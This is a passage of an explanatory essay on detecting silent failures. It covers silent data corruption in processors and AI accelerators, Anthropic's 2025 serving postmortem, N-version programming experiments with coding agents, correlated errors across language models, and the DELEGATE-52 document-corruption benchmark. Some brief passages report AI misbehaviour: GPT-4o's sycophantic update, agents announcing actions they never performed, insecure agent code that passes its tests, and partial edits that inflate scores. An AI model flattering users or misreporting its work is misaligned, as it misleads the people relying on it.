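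According to Meta, Fleetscanner covered the fleet every 45 to 60 days by 2025. If every test catches the defect, as in the inspection formula for aircraft parts, this shortens the average time to detection from nearly three months to a month or less. Meta also added Hardware Sentinel, which runs no tests but looks for cores that produce unusually many crashes and other exceptions in ordinary programs. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. Evidently, many cores that silently miscompute also cause visible errors at other times.

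### What happens to a suspect machine

When a machine fails one of Meta's tests, operators move it to a quarantine pool, where engineers study the defect and use what they learn to improve the tests. Alibaba normally retires the whole processor even if only one core is defective, which is affordable because so few processors are affected. Farron would instead disable a single bad core and keep using the others, but retire the processor if more than two cores are bad. This saves hardware but risks keeping defective cores in use, because when a defect affects all cores, some may fail thousands of times less often than others and pass the tests.

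When Alibaba's engineers could not determine within a reasonable time whether a processor was faulty, they sent it back to the manufacturer. Quarantine works well because an operator can remove one processor in a thousand without affecting the other 999.

### Corruption in AI training and inference

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips built to do many multiplications in parallel. In 2025, Meta reported the same rate of silent corruption in accelerators, about one device in a thousand, and added that they provide less diagnostic information than ordinary processors. During training, thousands of accelerators work in step and constantly exchange results, so one bad chip can affect the whole run.

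Meta describes two common outcomes when a number is corrupted during training. Sometimes the number becomes invalid ("NaN", for "not a number"). Any calculation that uses an invalid number also gives an invalid result, so the error spreads until the run halts. In other cases, the corrupted number stays within the normal range, and the chips use it to adjust the model as if it were correct. Training then appears to progress but does not improve the model, and it can take weeks or months for anyone to notice.

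*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on real defective hardware. A cloud provider gave the researchers 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators) that had failed its screening, and they trained the same model on each of these and on a healthy node. They fixed the exact order of instructions so that any two healthy nodes produced identical results and any difference came from a hardware error.

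The errors were mostly rare and came in bursts, and their frequency varied between nodes. On the worst node, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the computation were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in 100 million were. Some individual values were wrong by a factor of hundreds, but the gradient, which the training program uses to update the model, was never off by more than about 5% in overall size. During longer training, the loss, the standard measure of progress, stayed similar to that of the healthy node, though the models' weights drifted apart. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, most of the bad nodes did no visible harm, but a few caused sudden jumps in the loss that in some cases ruined the model.

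Three of the nodes made no errors in the test with a 16-layer model, but all three made errors in another test with a 32-layer model. On one of them, the error was negligible. Passing a known-answer test is therefore evidence of correct results only for similar work.

Company disclosures are the only evidence of how often silent corruption occurs in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures exclude corruption that nobody noticed.

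Once a model is in use, a corrupted chip affects the people it serves, possibly thousands of them. Meta warns that such errors can change what a language model writes and bypass rules on privacy or integrity. Researchers usually study this stage by fault injection, deliberately introducing errors, often by flipping a random bit. The Alibaba study is a reason to interpret such experiments cautiously, because random flips would hit the important bits of floating-point numbers more often than real defects did. The defects mostly changed the bits that hold the fine digits, and 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit numbers were smaller than 0.02%. But AI chips typically use shorter number formats with fewer fine digits, and in 32-bit numbers a fifth of the errors exceeded 5%.

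Operators of AI hardware also check it against known answers. The cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues runs a short training job on each new node and compares the outputs with stored correct values. It tests nodes again when a customer returns them. Some of the 15 bad nodes had passed these tests and failed them only after use in training. Meta likewise trains a model known to behave well for a few steps and checks the results. If a run produces invalid numbers, its engineers repeat a few steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they find the source, which works only if the error recurs.

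### Known-answer tests for agents

The AI agents in the earlier sections depend on every layer of software and hardware beneath them, down to the chip. In August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes all three to the company's serving infrastructure, the software and machines that run the models for customers.

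- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.
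- **Stray characters.** From 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally made the model produce text that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.
- **A compiler bug.** A change on the same day to how the servers choose the next word exposed an old defect in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The defect appeared only with certain configurations and could vanish when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, as the protective circuits of the Therac-20 hid a software error.

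Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These tests did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August because the reports continued and became more frequent. Even then, the reports did not suggest a single cause, because different users were seeing different bugs. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load distribution.

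User reports worked better here than for the Therac-25, though they still took weeks. They probably worked because many of the failures were easy for anyone to recognize, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence.

The routing bug would be hard to detect with general benchmarks. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its test tasks on a healthy server and 80% on a wrongly configured one. If the operator sends the tests by the same route as customers' requests, only a fraction reach the bad servers, so the overall pass rate drops only slightly. The right-hand column gives the approximate number of runs needed before and after the change to detect the drop four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

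| Share of test runs that reach bad servers | Overall pass rate | Runs needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.92% | 2.3 million each |
| 16% | 88.4% | 6,000 each |
| 100% (tests aimed at those servers) | 80% | 200 each |

One bad processor in a thousand would barely change the average accuracy of Meta's fleet, so Meta tests every machine and compares each result with the right answer. An operator of agents can copy this by sending the same tasks separately to each type of server, and to each version of the model, prompt and tools. Anthropic's announced remedies go some way in this direction, since it said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems, where a routing error would affect the evaluations too.

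Both of Meta's methods could plausibly be adapted to AI agents. Before each release, the operator could run long tasks in a copy of the real environment, as Fleetscanner does with machines that are out of service. The operator could also run short tasks, such as changing one booking in a test account, through the live system all day, as Ripple does with its short tests. The tau2-bench tasks, with their stored end states, are already of this kind. Given the runs that broke procedural rules, the stored answer should also include the steps the agent must not skip.

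The agent version is weaker than the original. If a core returns 0 when the answer is 156, one result is enough to suspect it. An agent's results vary from run to run even when nothing is broken, so the operator has to repeat each task and compare pass rates. The right answer to an agent's task also changes when the airline changes its fares or baggage rules. Quarantine also helps less, because a defect in the model itself is present in every copy. The operator can take a faulty group of servers out of service, but has to fix a faulty model or prompt by returning everyone to the previous version.

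The hardest problem is testing enough cases. Testers can't try every combination of numbers on a processor, even though its list of instructions is fixed, and users can ask an agent for almost anything. Testing whether an agent can move a flight would not reveal that it forgets the second of two requests, as happened with the traveller's bag.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, a failure for which it had no evaluation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Google's engineers handled such suspicions better. When someone suspected that a machine was faulty even though it passed every test, they tried to write a test that it would fail.

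For agents, that means turning user complaints into test cases. An engineer replays the conversation that a user complained about on each type of server and on the previous version, and looks for where the result changes. Facebook's engineers traced their fault to core 59 in a similar way, by holding one computation constant. The engineer needs the original conversation, but Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers may read one, especially if the user has not submitted it as feedback.

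## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repetition with coding agents

Known-answer tests work only on tasks with stored answers. For other tasks, an operator can repeat the work and compare the results. If Facebook's program had computed each file size on two cores, a comparison would have revealed the wrong zeros from core 59, because the second core did not have the defect. A mistake in the program itself would have gone undetected, since both cores would have run the same code.

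In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy for such mistakes. N teams write separate programs from one specification without consulting each other, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three versions of a program are each wrong on 1% of inputs. A majority vote can be wrong only where at least two versions are wrong. If the versions fail independently, both versions in a given pair are wrong on 1% of 1% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000. There are three pairs, so the vote fails on about 0.03% of inputs. If all three versions fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on 1% of inputs, as often as a single version.

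A common-mode failure occurs when several supposedly independent components fail on the same input or from the same cause. Even a few such failures remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs, and a tenth of those failures are common to all three while the rest are independent. The vote then fails on about 0.12% of inputs, four times the rate under full independence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to layers of AI safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if their failures always coincide.

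### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

By the mid-1980s engineers were running pairs of programs in critical equipment. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they differed. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system would react if both programs made the same mistake. Some advocates of this approach also wanted to test software by running two versions on many inputs and counting every agreement as correct, which would have removed the need for an oracle, a separate means of determining the correct output.

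John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, published their test of the independence assumption in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult textbooks. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

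Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They counted a run as a failure if any of the 241 outputs was wrong, even if the launch decision was right. Failures were rare. Six programs never failed, the average one failed on 702 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656.

To test for independence, they calculated from the individual failure rates how often several programs should fail at once:

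1. The product of all the success rates is the probability that no program fails on a given input.
2. For each program, they calculated the probability that it fails and all the others succeed, and added up these 27 figures.
3. They subtracted both results from 1, which leaves the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input.

If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would be expected to produce 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from different universities offered little protection against shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed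 on all of them, where chance would explain less than one shared failure.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose every program is correct on 99% of inputs and each has a 50% chance of failing on the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and any two fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson considered this explanation plausible, and their programmers had named very similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

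Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited numerical precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Some programs failed on the same inputs because of mistakes that looked unrelated.

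### The dispute

Avižienis and several of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The table draws on that reply, so it gives the critics' case as Knight and Leveson present it.

| Objection | Knight and Leveson's answer |
|---|---|
| Students wrote the programs as a class project, without a rigorous process | The programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates |
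| 200 acceptance tests are far too few | The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 tests only screened them for the experiment |
| A six-page specification leaves little room for variety | The critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which leaves even less |
| Programs that fail together mislead a voter only if they give the same wrong output | A new vote on each output separately gave identical results |
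| A more rigorous experiment found few identical faults | The critics counted faults in the code and did not test whether failures coincided |

The last answer is the strongest, because a voter compares outputs and never examines the code. Avižienis had also said only that shared errors would have a "low probability", without giving a number, so no experiment could have refuted him. But the critics were right that one small problem can't show how often failures coincide in other software, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves.

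NASA's David Eckhardt then led a similar experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. His team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting still helped in both experiments. According to the reply, groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single programs in the NASA experiment and about 18 times less often in the original.

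Those gains fall far short of what aviation would need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at extremely high levels of reliability. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would take about as many hours of testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

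### Coding agents as the programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models in five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked every model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 produced one that crashed and 4 produced one that gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers ran the remaining 48 programs on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against a new reference program.

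| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which several programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a voting group of three | About 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

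The last row is an estimate from the published counts. The 2026 figure, for example, comes from dividing the 115 expected coincidences by the 1,128 pairs of programs and multiplying by three, because each group of three programs contains three pairs.

Most of the failing programs had the same fault. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle whose diameter is the distance between the two farthest points contains all three.

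The counts published by Ron and colleagues imply that 16 programs, eight in Rust and four each in Python and Pascal, failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The programs made the same mistake despite differences in language and harness.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their evidence supports this for two other conditions, where the text doesn't say how to measure an angle and the choice matters in borderline cases. But the circle mistake is an error in geometry, and the specification there was hard but not ambiguous. Knight and Leveson made the same judgement about the shared faults in 1986. A clearer specification would remove the ambiguity about angles but might not prevent the geometry error.

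### Why both readings are right

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and 11,844 of them never failed. Voting reduced failures threefold, although it should have reduced them more than a thousandfold. A threefold reduction can still be useful, especially when an extra version costs little.

The two readings concern different faults. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and on at least 10,040 of them no other program failed. Its failures account for more than half of the average of 387 failures per program. In any group with two better programs, the vote removes nearly all of its errors, so the worst group failed only 419 times.

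Voting cannot correct the circle mistake when a group of three includes two or more of the 16 programs that share it. This happens in 4,400 of the 17,296 possible groups, or about a quarter. With five versions, the chance of a faulty majority would fall only to about 20%. If more than half of the programs had shared the mistake, adding versions would have increased that chance.

A better program would also have avoided the problem, since all 11 admitted Codex programs ran without failure. But the acceptance test could not have identified these programs, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program per configuration. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the possible reasons the agents made the same mistakes.

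### Do different models make different mistakes?

The following month, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and compared the rest. In an average problem, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 71.8%.

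Voting among three programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Combining different models helped most. Three programs from the same model achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 98% alone and 97% when paired with its strongest partner.

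Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, and they left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models. They read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of considering a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring its layout.

Language models also tend to make the same errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair are wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they erred at random. The actual rate was well above that, and it reached 97% for two related Llama models. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

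Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy, since their stronger models had more distinctive failures. The measures differ, because one records whether two models choose the same wrong answer and the other whether two programs fail the same test. Accurate models may also miss only questions with an especially attractive wrong option or a mistaken official answer.

### Using one model to check another

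These results are relevant to the common practice of having a second model repeat or review an agent's work. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and an equally accurate agent repeats them all. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about two or three tasks, and comparing their results will expose the other errors. If half of their errors are the same wrong answers on the same tasks, the comparison will miss 25.

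*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of all answer pairs with at least one error. Comparing the models' answers would miss exactly these shared errors.

An operator should therefore choose a checker by testing it on the agent's known failures, because its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it catches those errors. A different developer's model is a sensible starting point, but unrelated models can still make the same mistakes, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right. The high agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the study of ChatGPT conversations could partly reflect shared mistakes.

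Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the majority was wrong and another model was right. A vote discards the minority answer, whereas an operator who follows the example of the Gothenburg signals would stop and ask a person. This would cause false alarms, because a single model that disagrees with the other 14 will often be the one that is wrong.

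### Code that passes its tests and is still unsafe

The circle mistake survived the acceptance test because it affected few inputs, so enough random tests would have found it. A test can also miss a fault because it checks the wrong property, and then more tests of the same kind don't help. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for security flaws of this type in agents' code. They ran seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on 150 programming tasks with a security requirement. Among 1,030 valid runs, automatic security checks flagged 252 programs that had passed the functional tests, and the researchers confirmed that 170 of these were unsafe.

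| Type of flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a protection | 82 | It kept a dangerous function call from the original code |
| The agent added a new weakness | 52 | It wrote a password or signing key into the code |
| The agent's protection was incomplete | 36 | It tried to restrict access to files with a text comparison that an attacker can get around |

In one case, a program passed text from outside directly to the operating system as a command, so an attacker could run their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests contained only harmless text, so the program gave the expected output.

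The 170 cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find as many kinds of flaw as possible. They also did not manually review the programs that passed the security checks, and those programs may have contained more flaws.

Several of the frameworks include a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the flaw in the 170 confirmed cases. These cases are little evidence of how often such reviewers succeed, since they exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the agents repaired. In 107 of the 170 cases, at least three frameworks had left the same type of vulnerability in the same task. All seven frameworks used the same model and nearly identical instructions, so the study can't separate the model's blind spots from the difficulty of the tasks.

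A reviewer can miss a flaw even if its reasoning is sound. In one case, a planning agent broke a file-reading request into steps but left out a limit on which folders a user could open. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer confirmed that the program did everything the plan required. To notice the missing restriction, the reviewer would have needed a security requirement from outside the plan.

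## Checksums, and a round-trip test that shows language models corrupting documents

The reviewer who approved the unsafe file-reading program compared it only with the plan. Storage engineers can make an independent comparison with little computation by using a checksum, a number computed from the data earlier. The checksum lets a storage system detect that a file has changed since someone saved it, without knowing what the file contains.

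A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a block of data and stores with it. When a program reads the block later, it computes the number again, and a mismatch means the data or the checksum has changed. The simplest version adds up the values, so a block containing 12, 7 and 30 has the checksum 49. If the 7 turns into a 9, the new sum is 51. A plain sum would miss a swap of the 12 and the 7, so practical checksums usually also depend on the position of each value.

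### Corruption in 1.5 million disks

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) examined 41 months of logs from 1.53 million disks in Network Appliance storage systems. These systems keep a checksum with every 4-kilobyte block and verify it at every read. The study counted only corruption that the disks had not reported, and found about 400,000 checksum mismatches.

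| | Nearline disks (cheaper) | Enterprise disks |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in the study | 358,000 | 1.17 million |
| Disks with at least one mismatch | 3,088 (0.86%) | 767 (0.065%) |
| Share of mismatches found by scrubbing | 49% | 73% |

Scrubbing is the regular re-reading of all data. Without it, corruption in a file that nobody opens could stay hidden for years. These systems scrubbed each group of disks about once every two weeks, so if a scrub finds every mismatch, corruption stays hidden for about a week on average. The logs did not record scrubs that found nothing, so Bairavasundaram and colleagues could not confirm that every disk had been scrubbed.

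Systems found about 8% of the mismatches while rebuilding the contents of a failed disk from the other disks in its group. A corrupt block on one of those disks can then mean that data are lost. Aviation's rule on latent failures addresses this kind of failure pair. Bairavasundaram and colleagues recommend more aggressive scrubbing and enough spare information to survive two disk failures.

The worst 1% of corrupt disks produced more than half of the mismatches, while half of the corrupt disks had three or fewer and one had 33,000. A nearline disk had a 0.66% chance of developing a mismatch in its first 17 months, but after the first mismatch the chance of more was 60%. One storage system had 92 corrupt disks, which suggests a shared cause such as a faulty adapter. The study therefore suggests scrubbing a disk ahead of schedule when corruption seems likely. Similarly, when an agent's run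 fails, its operator can read more runs that used the same tool or prompt.

A checksum can't detect a lost write, in which a disk reports that it has saved a block but never does. The old block is still there, and its old checksum still matches. One disk model in the study sometimes reported that it had moved data from its temporary memory to permanent storage when it hadn't, and the data vanished if the disk then lost power. To catch lost writes, the systems also store with each block the file and position it belongs to, and compare this with what the file system expects. This check found problems on 365 disks. Scrubbing can't perform it, because only the file system knows which block belongs to which file.

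A lost write is much like the refund that an agent announces but never makes. In both cases, the component that should have acted reports that it did, and the record it failed to change still looks valid.

The systems also keep parity, an extra block computed from the data on several disks, which lets them rebuild a missing block. Sometimes a scrub finds that data and parity disagree although every checksum is valid. With only one parity block, the system can't tell which is wrong, so it recomputes the parity from the data. The two then agree, but if the data were wrong, the error becomes permanent. An operator who settles a conflict between two agents' records by overwriting one of them also risks making an error permanent.

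### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) uses the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B to explain where a system should check its data. Computer A reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network in packets. Computer B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. The disk, memory, software or network may damage the file on the way, and either computer may crash.

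The copying program can use an end-to-end check. After writing the file, computer B reads it back from its disk, computes a checksum and sends this to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If they differ, the program starts again. The check covers all the steps, including any that the designer forgot. The alternative is to make every step more reliable, but some steps depend on software that the program's author did not write.

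A case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows how data can be corrupted on a network that uses checksums. Gateways, the computers that connected several local networks, verified a checksum on each packet as it travelled from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that this made the network reliable, but the checksums did not protect data while a gateway held them in memory. One gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once in every million it passed on, and the checksums did not detect the errors. The fault corrupted some of the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

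Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for checks along the way. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and doesn't resend it, a file of 100 packets arrives whole 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets arrives whole about once in 23,000 attempts. Checking and resending individual packets saves time, but the final check is still necessary.

The same reasoning applies to confirmations. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified the sender when a message had reached the receiving computer. Application programmers found this of little use because they wanted to know whether that computer had acted on the message. Similarly, when an agent's tool call returns without an error, this often means only that the call was received. The end-to-end check for the traveller in the first section is to read her booking from the database after the agent has finished and compare it with her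 request.

Saltzer and colleagues also wrote that it was acceptable for an airline reservation system to lose an unconfirmed request in a crash, because the reservation agent would keep trying until the airline confirmed or refused it. That agent was a person, and an airline that replaces the person with an AI agent may remove an undocumented end-to-end check.

### A checksum for a calculation

A stored checksum works because the data are supposed to stay the same, so it can't verify a calculation, whose result is supposed to differ from its input. But some calculations, such as matrix multiplication, preserve a relation between input and output, and checking that relation takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. For example, the product of [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

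1. Add up the columns of the first matrix, which gives 4 and 6.
2. Multiply this row by the second matrix. The results are 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
3. Add up the columns of the product. They must give the same numbers, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

If a defective chip returns 23 instead of 22, the second column adds up to 73 and the check fails. Applying the same method to the rows gives expected sums of 41 and 93. The first row adds up to 42, so the error must be in the first row and second column, and subtracting 1 repairs it.

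The check works because adding up the rows of a matrix is a matrix multiplication, and how the multiplications are grouped doesn't change the result. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while step 2 takes only a million.

Some errors still get through. If the chip returned [[20, 21], [42, 51]], all four entries would be wrong, but every row and column sum would be right. Computers also round decimal numbers, so the two sums agree only approximately. The check therefore has to tolerate small differences, and it misses errors smaller than that tolerance. It also passes if someone supplied the wrong matrix.

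Matrix checksums suit AI chips because most of the computation in running a language model is multiplying large matrices. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, deliberately flipped bits in three open models on 13 tasks to see which errors affect the answers. Parts of the model that expand the data to more dimensions tended to dampen errors, while parts that reduce the dimensions amplified them. They therefore propose checksums only for layers that reduce the number of dimensions or keep it the same. Errors while generating the first word fragment of an answer did more harm than later ones, so they also suggest generating that fragment twice and comparing the two.

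Such checks protect the model from its hardware. The multiplications can all be correct in a run where the agent forgets the traveller's bag.

### Edits paired with their inverses

Text has no column sums to check, but some edits can be reversed. If an assistant splits a ledger into one file per type of expense, merging the files in the original order should restore the ledger. In April 2026 Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that uses this idea to measure how well language models preserve documents while editing them. The evaluation covers 19 models and 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

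1. The test starts with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Unrelated files on similar subjects accompany it, as they might in an office folder.
2. The model receives an instruction to edit the document.
3. In a new session, without any memory of the first, the model receives the instruction for the inverse edit. Neither instruction mentions that the edits cancel out.
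4. A program written for that domain breaks the result and the original into their elements, such as ingredients or ledger entries, and scores their similarity from 0 to 100.
5. The test continues from the model's own result with a different pair of edits, for ten round trips or 20 interactions in all.

An editing task would usually be checked against a correct version written by an expert. The round-trip test doesn't need one because the original document is the correct answer, and a perfect model would score 100 after any number of round trips. The test could therefore include 2,125 editing tasks without reference solutions.

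### What the models lost

After 20 interactions, the three best models of spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

The researchers examined four OpenAI models more closely. The dates are those of the model versions.

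| Score | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 interactions | 88.9 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| After 20 interactions | 49.5 | 60.5 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| After 20, with tools | 40.4 | 52.1 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| After 20, without unrelated files | 52.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 |

Tools made the results worse, although they let a model ignore the unrelated files. But the harness was basic, with tools to read, write and delete files and run Python, and none for replacing a single passage. Unless a model wrote code for an edit, it had to write out the whole file again and risked altering any line. The result is therefore weak evidence about harnesses with better editing tools.

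A score after two interactions is a poor predictor of the score after twenty. GPT-5.4 with tools and GPT-4.1 without them scored 89.2 and 88.9 after two interactions, but 68.3 and 49.5 after twenty. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, documents of 6,000 tokens scored slightly higher than documents of 1,000 tokens after two interactions (98.7 against 97.3), but 19 points lower after twenty.

Compounding the early loss also gives the wrong answer. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the content on every round trip, it would have had 56% left after ten, but it had 71.5%. One reason is that each document came with only five to ten pairs of edits, so some recurred. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair of edits ten times, it finished at 87.1, compared with 66.9 for a mixture of edits on the same documents. A test that repeats one task will therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be in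 varied work.

Most of the damage comes from large single drops in score, which the averages don't show. The researchers called a round trip a critical failure if the score dropped by at least 10 points, and such failures account for about 80% or more of the total loss for every model. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one. Many other runs went fairly well. A user who checks one or two edits will probably see good work and may stop checking before the bad edit comes.

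Better models also make errors that are harder to notice. In the weakest models, more than 70% of the loss was missing content, which a reader might notice because the document gets shorter. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only about a quarter of the loss was missing content, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the entries before and after an edit would therefore catch most of the damage done by the weak models but little of the damage done by the strong ones.

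All of these scores are for models released by March 2026, and models have been improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, while GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, scored 71.5. The scores are therefore a weak guide to how much today's models corrupt documents. The finding that short tests miss much of the damage is less likely to depend on the model.

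### What a round trip can't see

Many edits cannot be reversed. Nobody can recover a report from its summary, or the original wording from a friendlier rewrite. DELEGATE-52 sometimes works around this by having the model keep notes, such as a separate file recording the original order of sections it rearranges. But DELEGATE-52 leaves out open-ended rewriting and deletion, which are a large part of office work.

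A round-trip test can also miss an error that the return step undoes. Suppose the model files a taxi fare under meals when it splits the ledger. Merging the files restores the ledger exactly, so the model gets a perfect score despite the wrong edit. Similarly, one of Google's defective cores encrypted data wrongly but recovered the original when it decrypted the result. The test's designers consider it improbable that a model makes an error and then its exact opposite. That is reasonable for a garbled number, but a correct merge erases the taxi fare mistake without a second error.

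A model that returned the document unchanged would also score 100. To check for this, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 editing steps. By its classification, the models attempted the edit in 93.8% of them but carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7%. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores probably overstate how well the models do the full task.

Other limits of the test lower the scores. For example, if the model corrects a spelling mistake in the original, the comparison can count the correction as damage. The comparison programs ignore spacing and some other harmless differences, and the designers fixed any program they found rejecting a sound result. Some unfair deductions probably remain, as do some errors in details that the programs don't examine. The score also can't show whether a loss occurred in the edit or in its inverse.

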